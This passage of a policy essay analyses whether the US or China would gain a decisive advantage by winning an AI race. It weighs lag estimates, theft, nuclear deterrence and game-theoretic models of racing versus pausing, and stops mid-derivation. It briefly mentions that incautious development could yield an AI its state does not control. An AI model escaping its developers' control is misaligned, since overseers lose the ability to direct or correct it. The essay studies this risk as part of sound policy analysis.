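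The gap then shrank. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The newsletter Interconnects estimated that K3 had cut the lag from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. The blogger Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated a lag of at least four months, and probably six. K3 was weaker at hacking, which matters more to a military rival than building websites does. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

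The lag may have grown again since then. New American rules restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that both measures are delaying leading Chinese models. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects to need 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months. A reasonable estimate of the lag in December 2026 is therefore about half a year,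 give or take a few months.

Some reports say instead that the gap has nearly vanished. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which found Anthropic's top model only 2.7 per cent ahead of its best Chinese rival in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent in October. These are differences in score, which can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores on the same test are rising, so they don't contradict a lag of half a year.

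Estimates in months have their own problem, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models one at a time, so progress comes in jumps. Suppose a new Chinese model scores a little better than an American model released nine months ago and a little worse than one released four months ago. Its lag is nine months measured against the older model and four measured against the newer one. Scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

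A lag of six months doesn't mean that China would have reached the same point by itself six months later. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. They separate Chinese capabilities that come from domestic chips, talent and data from those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for tougher measures, and "much" is imprecise. But if the committee is broadly right, some of China's speed depends on having a leader to follow, and Chinese developers would find it harder to overtake than to keep up.

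A lead is hard to keep while the leader sells access to its models, because rivals can train their own models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that distillation could undercut American controls on chip exports. If a laboratory kept its best system to itself, rivals would have to steal the system or work out how to build their own. Today's six-month gap could therefore be a poor guide to the gap when it matters most.

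### Whether the gap widens

Reaching "AGI" or "superintelligence" need not bring a sudden jump in power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Power over a rival may require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume instead that some level gives its owner power over everyone below it, even a rival just one level behind. If a wide gap is needed, whether a lead of a few months is decisive depends on how many levels AI advances in that time.

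Suppose a developer's software doubles in efficiency every year. A rival six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's efficiency. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead amounts to six doublings, and the leader's software is 64 times as efficient as the rival's. Aschenbrenner has this kind of growth in mind when he says that a lead of months might be decisive. Zvi made a related point about K3. He thought its lag was shorter than earlier ones, but added that "the months are denser now".

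Now suppose the monthly doublings stop after a year because the software has reached one of the ceilings Ord describes. The rival follows the same path six months later. The leader is 64 times ahead for half a year, then the rival catches up over the next six months. When progress is fast, a short head start can therefore produce an enormous but temporary lead. The lead lasts only if the rival lacks something it needs, such as chips or a crucial idea, or if the leader uses its period of superiority to stop the rival.

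Followers may be able to keep up with the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and a co-author that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. But more efficient algorithms could offset the diminishing returns, especially if each generation of AI finds better algorithms for the next.

Theft could close the gap much faster. Security specialists rate companies on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, most people who apply the scale place AI companies at level two or three, and no quick fix would raise them to four or five within months. A state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the leader's model at once, though it still needs enough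 chips and skill to run and improve it. The risk of theft is a strong objection for now to the claim that the leader's advantage would last, but it would lose force if AI made networks much easier to defend. The risk also gives the leader a reason to put security ahead of speed.

An intelligence explosion might also give the leading state an AI it doesn't control, and a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can direct the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast, incautious development makes losing control more likely, so the winner may gain nothing from the scenario that would widen its lead most. This makes a decisive advantage less likely but still possible, and how much less likely depends on how hard the AI is to control.

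### Turning better AI into power

In a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the analyst Karl Mueller lists four capabilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide: irresistible military and cyber power, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. He expects AGI to arrive no earlier than the 2030s, and thinks integrating it into major economies and armed forces will take more than a few years after that.

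Some historical evidence supports this kind of delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast factories can make them.

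The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the RAND collection, gives the example of an AI that invents a brilliant way to coordinate drone swarms. Someone still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to make thousands of small decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved want different things and hide what they know, and a more intelligent AI doesn't resolve these conflicts.

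Slow adoption by itself wouldn't remove the leader's advantage. If both sides need two years to turn a new AI system into working weapons, a leader with a six-month lead still has the weapons six months earlier. But if the leader needs 24 months and its rival, starting six months later, needs only 12, the rival has its weapons six months before the leader. The slower adoption is, the more the outcome depends on who adopts well. A long delay also gives everyone else time to see what is coming and prepare.

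Software attacks are the main exception, because they require no new factories. A leader might use a six-month lead to break into a rival's data centres and sabotage its AI, extending that lead. Mateusz doubts this would be easy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years of preparation, much of it spent gathering intelligence about one target. He thinks this intelligence work would be harder for AI to automate than writing the code, and that China would guard its AI programme better than Iran guarded its centrifuges. AI has become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws since he wrote, so his argument now depends mostly on the difficulty of gathering intelligence.

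### Nuclear weapons and the limits of superiority

Fearon's main objection is that even an overwhelming lead in AI wouldn't let one nuclear power conquer another. Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear missiles removed that condition. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which states bid by accepting risk. The weaker state may win if it cares more about the outcome.

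To escape this situation, the leader would need either a first strike that destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Suppose the enemy has ten submarines at sea and the leader has an independent 99 per cent chance of sinking each one. There is still almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one submarine survives to retaliate. Fearon adds that the leader couldn't calculate the odds with confidence, because nobody can rehearse such an operation. The enemy can also make the task harder with decoys, random movements and control systems not connected to outside networks.

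Missile defence has similar problems. An enemy can overwhelm it with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling small bombs into the country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. Fearon points to Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that Russia has been developing, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Advocates of racing can reply that a superintelligence might find methods that nobody today can imagine. Fearon likens such debates to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If we allow a superintelligence any power consistent with physics, he argues, the only rational course is to try to destroy all work on it worldwide at once, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.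 He instead proposes some limits, such as that a superintelligence can't predict a private coin toss or forecast precisely how a war will unfold.

He does make exceptions. If AI could control the minds of a rival's leaders, nuclear weapons wouldn't help, though he regards this as fanciful. A country ahead in AI that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own might win a conventional war over territory that isn't vital to a nuclear power. China might, for instance, use better targeting to knock out American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally lack the protection of nuclear deterrence.

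Fearon argues convincingly that a few months' lead would not let the United States or China occupy the other. The argument is weaker if the AI lead lasts for years or if a defender has to respond quickly. New submarines and torpedoes take years to build, so a defender facing a sudden breakthrough would have to rely mostly on the forces it already had. But the attacker would also need time to build new weapons, and its government would have to be very confident to risk its cities on an untested plan.

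### What a winner would do with a year

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what the United States would do with its lead if it reached AGI a year, or at most two, before China. China would then know that AGI is possible, have some idea of how to build it and have every reason to hurry.

The government that gets AGI first could try to sabotage China's AI programmes by hacking them, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could try to appease China by sharing or licensing the technology. Or it could do nothing, and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 per cent until Chinese AGIs come into use. Gwern rejects the reply that the AGI will think of something, because a better planner doesn't help if the government would refuse to carry out any plan that would work.

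The United States was in a similar position after 1945. It alone had the atomic bomb for four years, and it neither attacked the Soviet Union nor prevented it from building its own. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack. Gwern considers this a workable plan for keeping American supremacy, but thinks it was never going to happen. Mateusz adds that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, and infers that it would probably not attack China to keep a lead in AI. That is reasonable evidence, but American leaders in those cases expected that they could deter the new nuclear power. They might act differently if they expected a rival to gain permanent control over them.

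Mateusz also uses the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to show that much stronger states can fail to impose their will. These examples support a narrower conclusion than he draws. American forces overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within months and then failed to establish the political order they wanted. The winner of a race to superintelligence might be content to disarm its rivals without governing them, but a country that hopes to spread its values around the world needs much more than a military victory.

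Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given one of the more specific answers to Gwern's question. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes at length, he proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its chip supply, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share AI's benefits with countries that support it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain. The plan involves no conquest, but it requires China to stay behind long enough to give up competing. Mateusz thought China was too close behind for that. The delays that Chinese developers reported in November 2026 make Amodei's plan look somewhat more realistic, though even nine months is very little time to settle the terms of a new world order.

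### How an unreal advantage can cause a real race

Governments could still believe in a decisive advantage. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. If Chinese leaders wrongly expect an American superintelligence to disarm China, they have a reason to race, or even to attack the data centres first. The United States might race in response, even if its own experts agreed with Fearon.

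Leaders' beliefs can also make a race less likely. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting Americans pay for the breakthrough and then making better use of it. They may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Leaders with these beliefs would have little reason to hurry, even if being first did give a decisive advantage, though they might still invest heavily in espionage.

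A government deciding whether to race needs to know whether the first to build superintelligence would gain a lasting advantage. An adviser who thinks it would not could do more good by persuading both sides of this than by helping one of them win.

### Three kinds of prize

| Prize | What the second to finish loses | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | Its independence, for good | A technology race between states, probably with an arms race along the way |
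| A large but temporary lead | Profits or military standing, until it catches up | A commercial race, and an arms race where the lead has military uses |
| Benefits that spread | Very little, and it avoids the cost of going first | Neither |

If the winner takes all, a state that finishes even a day late may lose everything, so each state has reason to accept great sacrifices and risks to finish first. Aschenbrenner describes a prize of this kind, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a competition a race only if this is the prize.

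A temporary lead justifies only limited effort. If being first earns a company an extra $20 billion a month until its rival catches up six months later, the lead is worth $120 billion. A crash programme that raises the company's chance of being first from one half to three quarters is then worth at most a quarter of that, or $30 billion. Companies compete for prizes of this size and may cut corners to win them. States may also compete if the lead brings better weapons, but that would be an arms race rather than a technology race.

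If the benefits of superintelligence spread quickly, waiting becomes attractive. In late July, Moonshot published K3's weights for anyone to download (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's figures from May, the best models with public weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A country that can wait four months can get most of the benefits of these models without paying to develop them. It can't count on superintelligence being released the same way, because a company or government that thought its system gave it a decisive advantage would have strong reason to withhold it.

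Present evidence best fits a temporary lead. American companies have stayed ahead for years, but only by months, and imitation, theft and nuclear weapons all limit what such a lead can achieve. A decisive, lasting advantage would require three conditions that nobody has yet observed together: AI research that speeds up dramatically, a rival that can't follow, and a quick way to turn superior software into control over a nuclear power. These conditions are possible, and a government may reasonably prepare for them. But because the chance of such an advantage is small, so is the expected benefit of sacrificing safety to win it.

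## When racing is the best choice: models of two rivals

A state that would gain by finishing first still has to decide how much danger to accept. Premise 5 is that the danger of hurrying does not outweigh the gain. Researchers have studied this trade-off with small mathematical models, most of which have two rivals who each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Although these models cannot show how dangerous superintelligence is, they can help work out how dangerous it would have to be before a self-interested state held back, and whether a state that expects its rival to race should race too.

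### How much safety a racer gives up

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

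A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. It doesn't care who succeeds if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, and the larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if µ is 0.5 and very little if µ is 10.

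Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If n teams all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. It stops cutting safety when se/µ equals 1/n, so s = µ/(en), or 1 if that exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity rises and as more teams join.

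If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take larger risks. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its margin over the runner-up. This is just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by undercutting it. With e = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. In both cases s again cannot exceed 1.

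These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | e | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the safest condition is for teams to know nobody's capability, not even their own. In the top row, teams without this information already take full precautions, so information can only reduce safety. Teams that learn they are nearly level cut safety drastically, while teams that learn they are far apart have no precautions left to add. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity, as the bottom row shows.

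More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a large field is unlikely to consist entirely of weak teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

The result about information depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that rule with a probability of winning that depends on the gap between two states' scores. A race's "decisiveness" is how strongly the gap affects that probability. At a decisiveness of 1, a state 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time, and at 20 it wins 98 per cent. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that publishing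 every state's capabilities makes a race safer than letting each state know only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. They cite Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

*Racing to the Precipice* is therefore not a general argument for secrecy. Another reason is that its finding concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, not knowledge of whether the rival is keeping a promise to go slowly, although an inspector who checks the promise may learn both.

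The 2013 model has a more basic limitation as a test of premise 5. It assumes that some team always builds the AI, so it only describes how recklessly teams behave once they are racing.

### When either side's haste endangers both

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose either a baseline programme or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of building AGI. If only one accelerates, the other still builds it with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

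Take A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.2. The table gives the expected payoff to the country choosing the row.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 | 20 − c |
| Race | 80 − c | 50 − c |

If the rival holds back, racing raises the expected prize by 30 but subtracts c from the payoff. In general, the gain in expected prize is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is less than this gain (30 in this example), the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is greater, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

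The formula combines three of the premises. A − B is the advantage of being first (premise 3), 0.5 − x is how much hurrying raises the chance of being first (premise 4), and c is the danger (premise 5). If hurrying raises that chance only from 50 to 55 per cent, the switch comes at c = 5. If the winner's lead is temporary and A − B is 20 instead of 100, the switch comes at c = 6.

If the rival races, racing is better by 30 however great the danger, because both payoffs in the right-hand column contain −c. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium in this model, even when both countries are convinced that the race is a disaster.

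A larger danger makes restraint easier to start. Given these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is at least 30/c. That requires 97 per cent confidence in the rival at c = 31, 50 per cent at c = 60 and only 10 per cent at c = 300. An agreement would therefore be stable in theory but very fragile in practice when c is just above 30.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, which brings in the chance of arrival per round.

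### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Few people can say whether c is above or below 30, but they may find it easier to estimate how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing the race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the argument in those terms. Its author, who teaches philosophy, was answering Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates.

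Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AGI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, then retaliate if it is attacked. But if AGI is as dangerous as safety advocates think, building it and "firing" it are the same act, and a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

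In the reply, winning is worth 1, losing costs 1, and a catastrophe costs each side k. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get 0. If anyone builds it, a catastrophe follows with probability q, and it doesn't matter whether one side builds or both. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q) − qk. This is worse than the 0 it would get from a mutual pause once q exceeds 1/(1 + k):

- If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (k = 1), the game becomes a stag hunt above a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe.
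- If it is 9 times as bad, the switch comes at 10 per cent.
- If it is 99 times as bad, the switch comes at 1 per cent.

Ash's figure of 50 per cent is therefore correct only for someone who thinks human extinction or permanent loss of control is no worse than winning is good. The post calls k = 9 conservative and k = 99 plausible.

Ash is right that a state does worse by holding back alone. If the rival builds, building too gives −qk, while holding back gives −qk − (1 − q), which is worse unless catastrophe is certain. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so it does not affect the choice, just as in RAND's model. Here too, the choice depends on how confident a state is that its rival will hold back. With k = 9 and q at 10 per cent, it would have to be certain before holding back itself. With q at 20 per cent, it would need to be about 44 per cent sure. Ash accepts that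 verification and assurance are the hard part.

The value of k is partly a moral judgement, and it could be low. A commenter on the post pointed out that the winner might gain control of everything humanity could ever use, which could make victory as good as doom is bad. The commenter also noted that a leader might hope superintelligence would save them personally from ageing and death. Such a leader might race at a risk that most citizens would reject.

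The post also assumes that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. If superintelligence would benefit the loser as well, mutual racing looks better. Suppose the loser loses only half as much as the winner gains, and k is 9. Both sides then prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when the risk is below about 2.7 per cent, so there is no dilemma for a treaty to solve.

Katja Grace, lead author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, had made much the same argument in December 2022 in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In her ordinary arms race, building weapons takes 1 from a side's payoff, and a side with more weapons takes the other's possessions, worth 10. Each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds. She then added a chance that building by either side destroys everything both have. If that chance is 50 per cent, a side that builds alone has an expected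 payoff of −1, compared with 0 if both pause, so it should pause if its rival does. If its rival builds, its expected payoff is −6 from building and −10 from pausing, so it should build.

Grace's payoffs produce this stag hunt whenever the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, building is a mistake even against a rival who builds, because it costs 1 and there is almost nothing left to save. She stresses that she made up the numbers, and that extinction is far more than ten times as bad as paying for an AI programme.

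### When pausing is best even against a racer

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result. They argue that a sufficiently dangerous superintelligence would give each state a selfish reason to pause, whatever its rival did. Their model has five quantities:

- C is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1.
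- W is the winner's advantage. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 it gets nothing.
- s is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. A racer that wins therefore has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.
- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ measures how uncertain the result is for a given gap between the two sides.

As in *Racing to the Precipice*, giving up safety makes a state faster. If the two states are equally capable and only one races, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−b)), where b = (1 − s)/σ and exp(b) means 2.718 to the power b. With σ = 0.1, this probability is 82 per cent.

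At equal capability, mutual pausing is stable if

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−b)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1,

and pausing is best whatever the rival does if

C ≥ sW(exp(b) − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

| σ | W | Mutual pausing is stable above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | C = 1.6 | C = 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | C = 0.8 | C = 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | C = 0.8 | C = 5.9 |

The top row follows from the probability of each outcome. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50 to 69.5 per cent, but also raises the chance of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 per cent. The extra risk outweighs the gain if a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (C above 1.6). If the rival races, pausing cuts the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18.2 per cent and reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, so pausing is the better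 choice only if C is about 8.9 or more.

Roussel and colleagues name four kinds of outcome. In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is that both states race, as happens below 1.6 in the top row. "Trust" is the stag hunt again. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause without needing to trust each other. "Subversion" occurs only when one state is ahead. The leader, which is likely to win anyway, pauses to avoid a catastrophe, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

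Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. It wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing. At C = 2 the leader pauses and the laggard races, although two equal states could have sustained a mutual pause. At C = 5 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, the laggard then prefers to pause too, and mutual pausing is the only stable outcome. Two equal states would still have to trust each other to pause. A clear lead can therefore make restraint harder or easier, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be.

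In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures doubt about which state will win. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and conclude that such doubt encourages pausing. But in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100 per cent, so one of them always builds superintelligence. The inverse of σ is the decisiveness that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. The middle row of the table shows that restraint is easier when cutting corners is a less reliable way to win, but it doesn't cover a state that doubts superintelligence is feasible.

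They also claim as an advance that C can exceed 1, whereas Armstrong and colleagues put disaster at the bottom of a scale from 0 to 1. The two scales are equivalent because only the relative sizes of winning, losing and catastrophe affect anyone's choice. A model with catastrophe cost C and advantage W gives the same choices as one with enmity e = W/(1 + C). For example, C = 9 and W = 1 correspond to an enmity of 0.1. The model's new feature is the yes-or-no choice between racing and pausing, which creates thresholds where the older model had gradual changes in safety.

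The 15 per cent risk from racing is a judgement drawn from surveys of experts. Raising it to 30 per cent makes mutual pausing easier to sustain, lowering the threshold from 1.6 to 0.6, but it raises the threshold for pausing against a racer from 8.9 to about 21. The second threshold rises because, in this model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster. The racer beats a pausing rival 95 per cent of the time, so the rival's caution hardly ever affects what kind of system gets built.

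### Why the models disagree

RAND's model and the LessWrong post imply that a state should always race if its rival is racing, while Roussel and colleagues find that it should sometimes pause. The disagreement is over whether a state's restraint lowers its own risk when its rival is already racing.

In RAND's model, both countries incur c as soon as either hurries, even if the careful country finishes first. This assumption makes sense if c mostly represents the danger of war, since a hurried programme can provoke a war before anyone finishes. It makes less sense for loss of control, which should depend on which system gets built.

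Suppose instead that the countries incur c only when a hurried programme wins. With A − B = 100 and x = 0.2, mutual restraint is then stable above c = 37.5, and holding back is best even against a racer above c = 150. A careful country facing a racer still wins 20 per cent of the time, and when c is large enough, that chance of a safe win is worth more than the even chance it would get by racing too. RAND's numbers now give the same three ranges as Roussel and colleagues' model does for equal states.

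In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that "pauses" still has an 18 per cent chance of building a safe superintelligence before a racing rival, so pausing there means running a careful programme rather than stopping work. If the state instead builds nothing, the racing rival wins for certain, and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent whether or not the state joins the race. C then no longer affects the choice, and racing is always the better reply. Their argument for pausing unilaterally therefore supports going slowly and carefully, but not stopping while a rival continues.

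In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) bases his theory on the case where restraint changes nothing. The shared danger then drops out of each player's choice, which he calls the "cancellation effect". This creates a "suicide region", in which rivals deploy AGI even though they expect the result to be worse than nothing. A larger catastrophe makes more deployments harmful but doesn't change the players' reasons for deploying, so the region grows. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters along the way will not slow the race.

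Tan contrasts this with RAND's finding that a large danger makes cooperation possible. He explains that RAND models a choice made before the race begins, while his players assume their opponent will accelerate. The two results are compatible, because he is in effect describing the right-hand column of RAND's table. Whether his conclusion applies to today's governments depends on whether their rivals are already committed to racing, and on his assumptions that the loser gets almost nothing and that the loser's restraint does not reduce the danger.

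Tan proposes two ways to reduce the incentive to race. A winner could promise to share the prize, which reduces A − B and so weakens the reason to race in both columns of RAND's table. Or a government could make a developer personally liable for unsafe deployment, so that part of the cost falls on whoever causes it and no longer cancels. Tan acknowledges that nobody can collect damages after an extinction, but he argues that the threat of liability would still deter developers because they can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

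Grace's essay gives an example at the opposite extreme. In her spreadsheet model, each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In the example, unaligned AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends everything on speed and would make somewhat worse use of victory. The other side's best choice is still to spend everything on safety, even though this reduces its chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero, because its work gets the rival halfway to full safety. The result depends on the rival using that work, which a hurried developer might not do.

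In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. A runner-up could therefore also help by visibly slowing down, provided the leader responds to the wider gap by easing off. Restraint by the leader may help too, because an American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers if they rely partly on American models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing firms facing a danger that depends on how far the most advanced system has got ahead of safety. If the risk is high enough, pacing is the firms' only equilibrium among strategies that depend only on current conditions.

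Premise 5 is therefore weaker than its supporters often assume, but for a narrower reason than its critics sometimes give. A large shared danger makes a mutual pause stable in every model here that allows one, but it makes a unilateral pause sensible only if that pause reduces the danger. How much it would do so is a factual question about safety research, theft and rivals' behaviour, which cannot be settled with a payoff table.

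### Models and decision-makers

All these results assume that each side knows its payoffs and chooses what is best for it. RAND's model also assumes that both countries see the same benefits and dangers. Suppose instead that the gain from racing is 30, but country 1 believes c is 40 and country 2 believes it is 20. Country 2 races whatever country 1 does. Country 1 would have kept an agreement, but it expects country 2 to race and so races too. The same thing happens if country 1 merely thinks that country 2 isn't worried. Evidence of danger helps only if both governments accept it and each knows that the other does.

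A payoff table for "the United States" also leaves out differences in interests within the country. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration has to win elections every four years, which may lead it to choose policies that are bad for the country in the long run. Grace made a similar point about companies in Time in 2023, writing that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the investors and researchers who hope to become rich or famous do.

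In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game of this kind in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

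Safe play did not differ significantly between the groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent, although the researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. Players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker because the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not in another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the findings need to be replicated.

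The setback in this experiment also fell only on the player who had taken the risks, so it doesn't test how people respond to a catastrophe that would hit both sides, which is central to the models. The players had no advisers, no chance to negotiate and only modest sums at stake. Still, the experiment gives some reason to doubt that governments would respond to danger as smoothly as the formulas imply, especially after seeing a rival cut corners.

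Companies and states are hurrying, but that doesn't settle whether they should. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities that each rush to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. A city that sees its neighbours pulling learns what they believe or fear, but not what is inside the horses.

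## How the expected date changes the incentive to race

If racing or holding back is modeled as a one-off choice, the incentive to race is the same whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty. In practice, a nearer date can make racing more or less attractive, depending mostly on how the prize compares with the danger and on whether hurrying brings the date forward or only changes who gets there first. Most people assume that a nearer date makes racing more attractive, and the collection by Kreps and colleagues starts from the view that the contest between the United States and China is "likely to intensify" as AGI approaches.

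### From a median date to a yearly chance

To weigh a forecast against this year's costs, a government needs the yearly chance of arrival, which is the probability that the technology arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If that chance, h, is the same every year, the probability of getting through N years without an arrival is (1 − h)^N. Setting this equal to one half gives the yearly chance that goes with a median of N years:

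h = 1 − 2^(−1/N).

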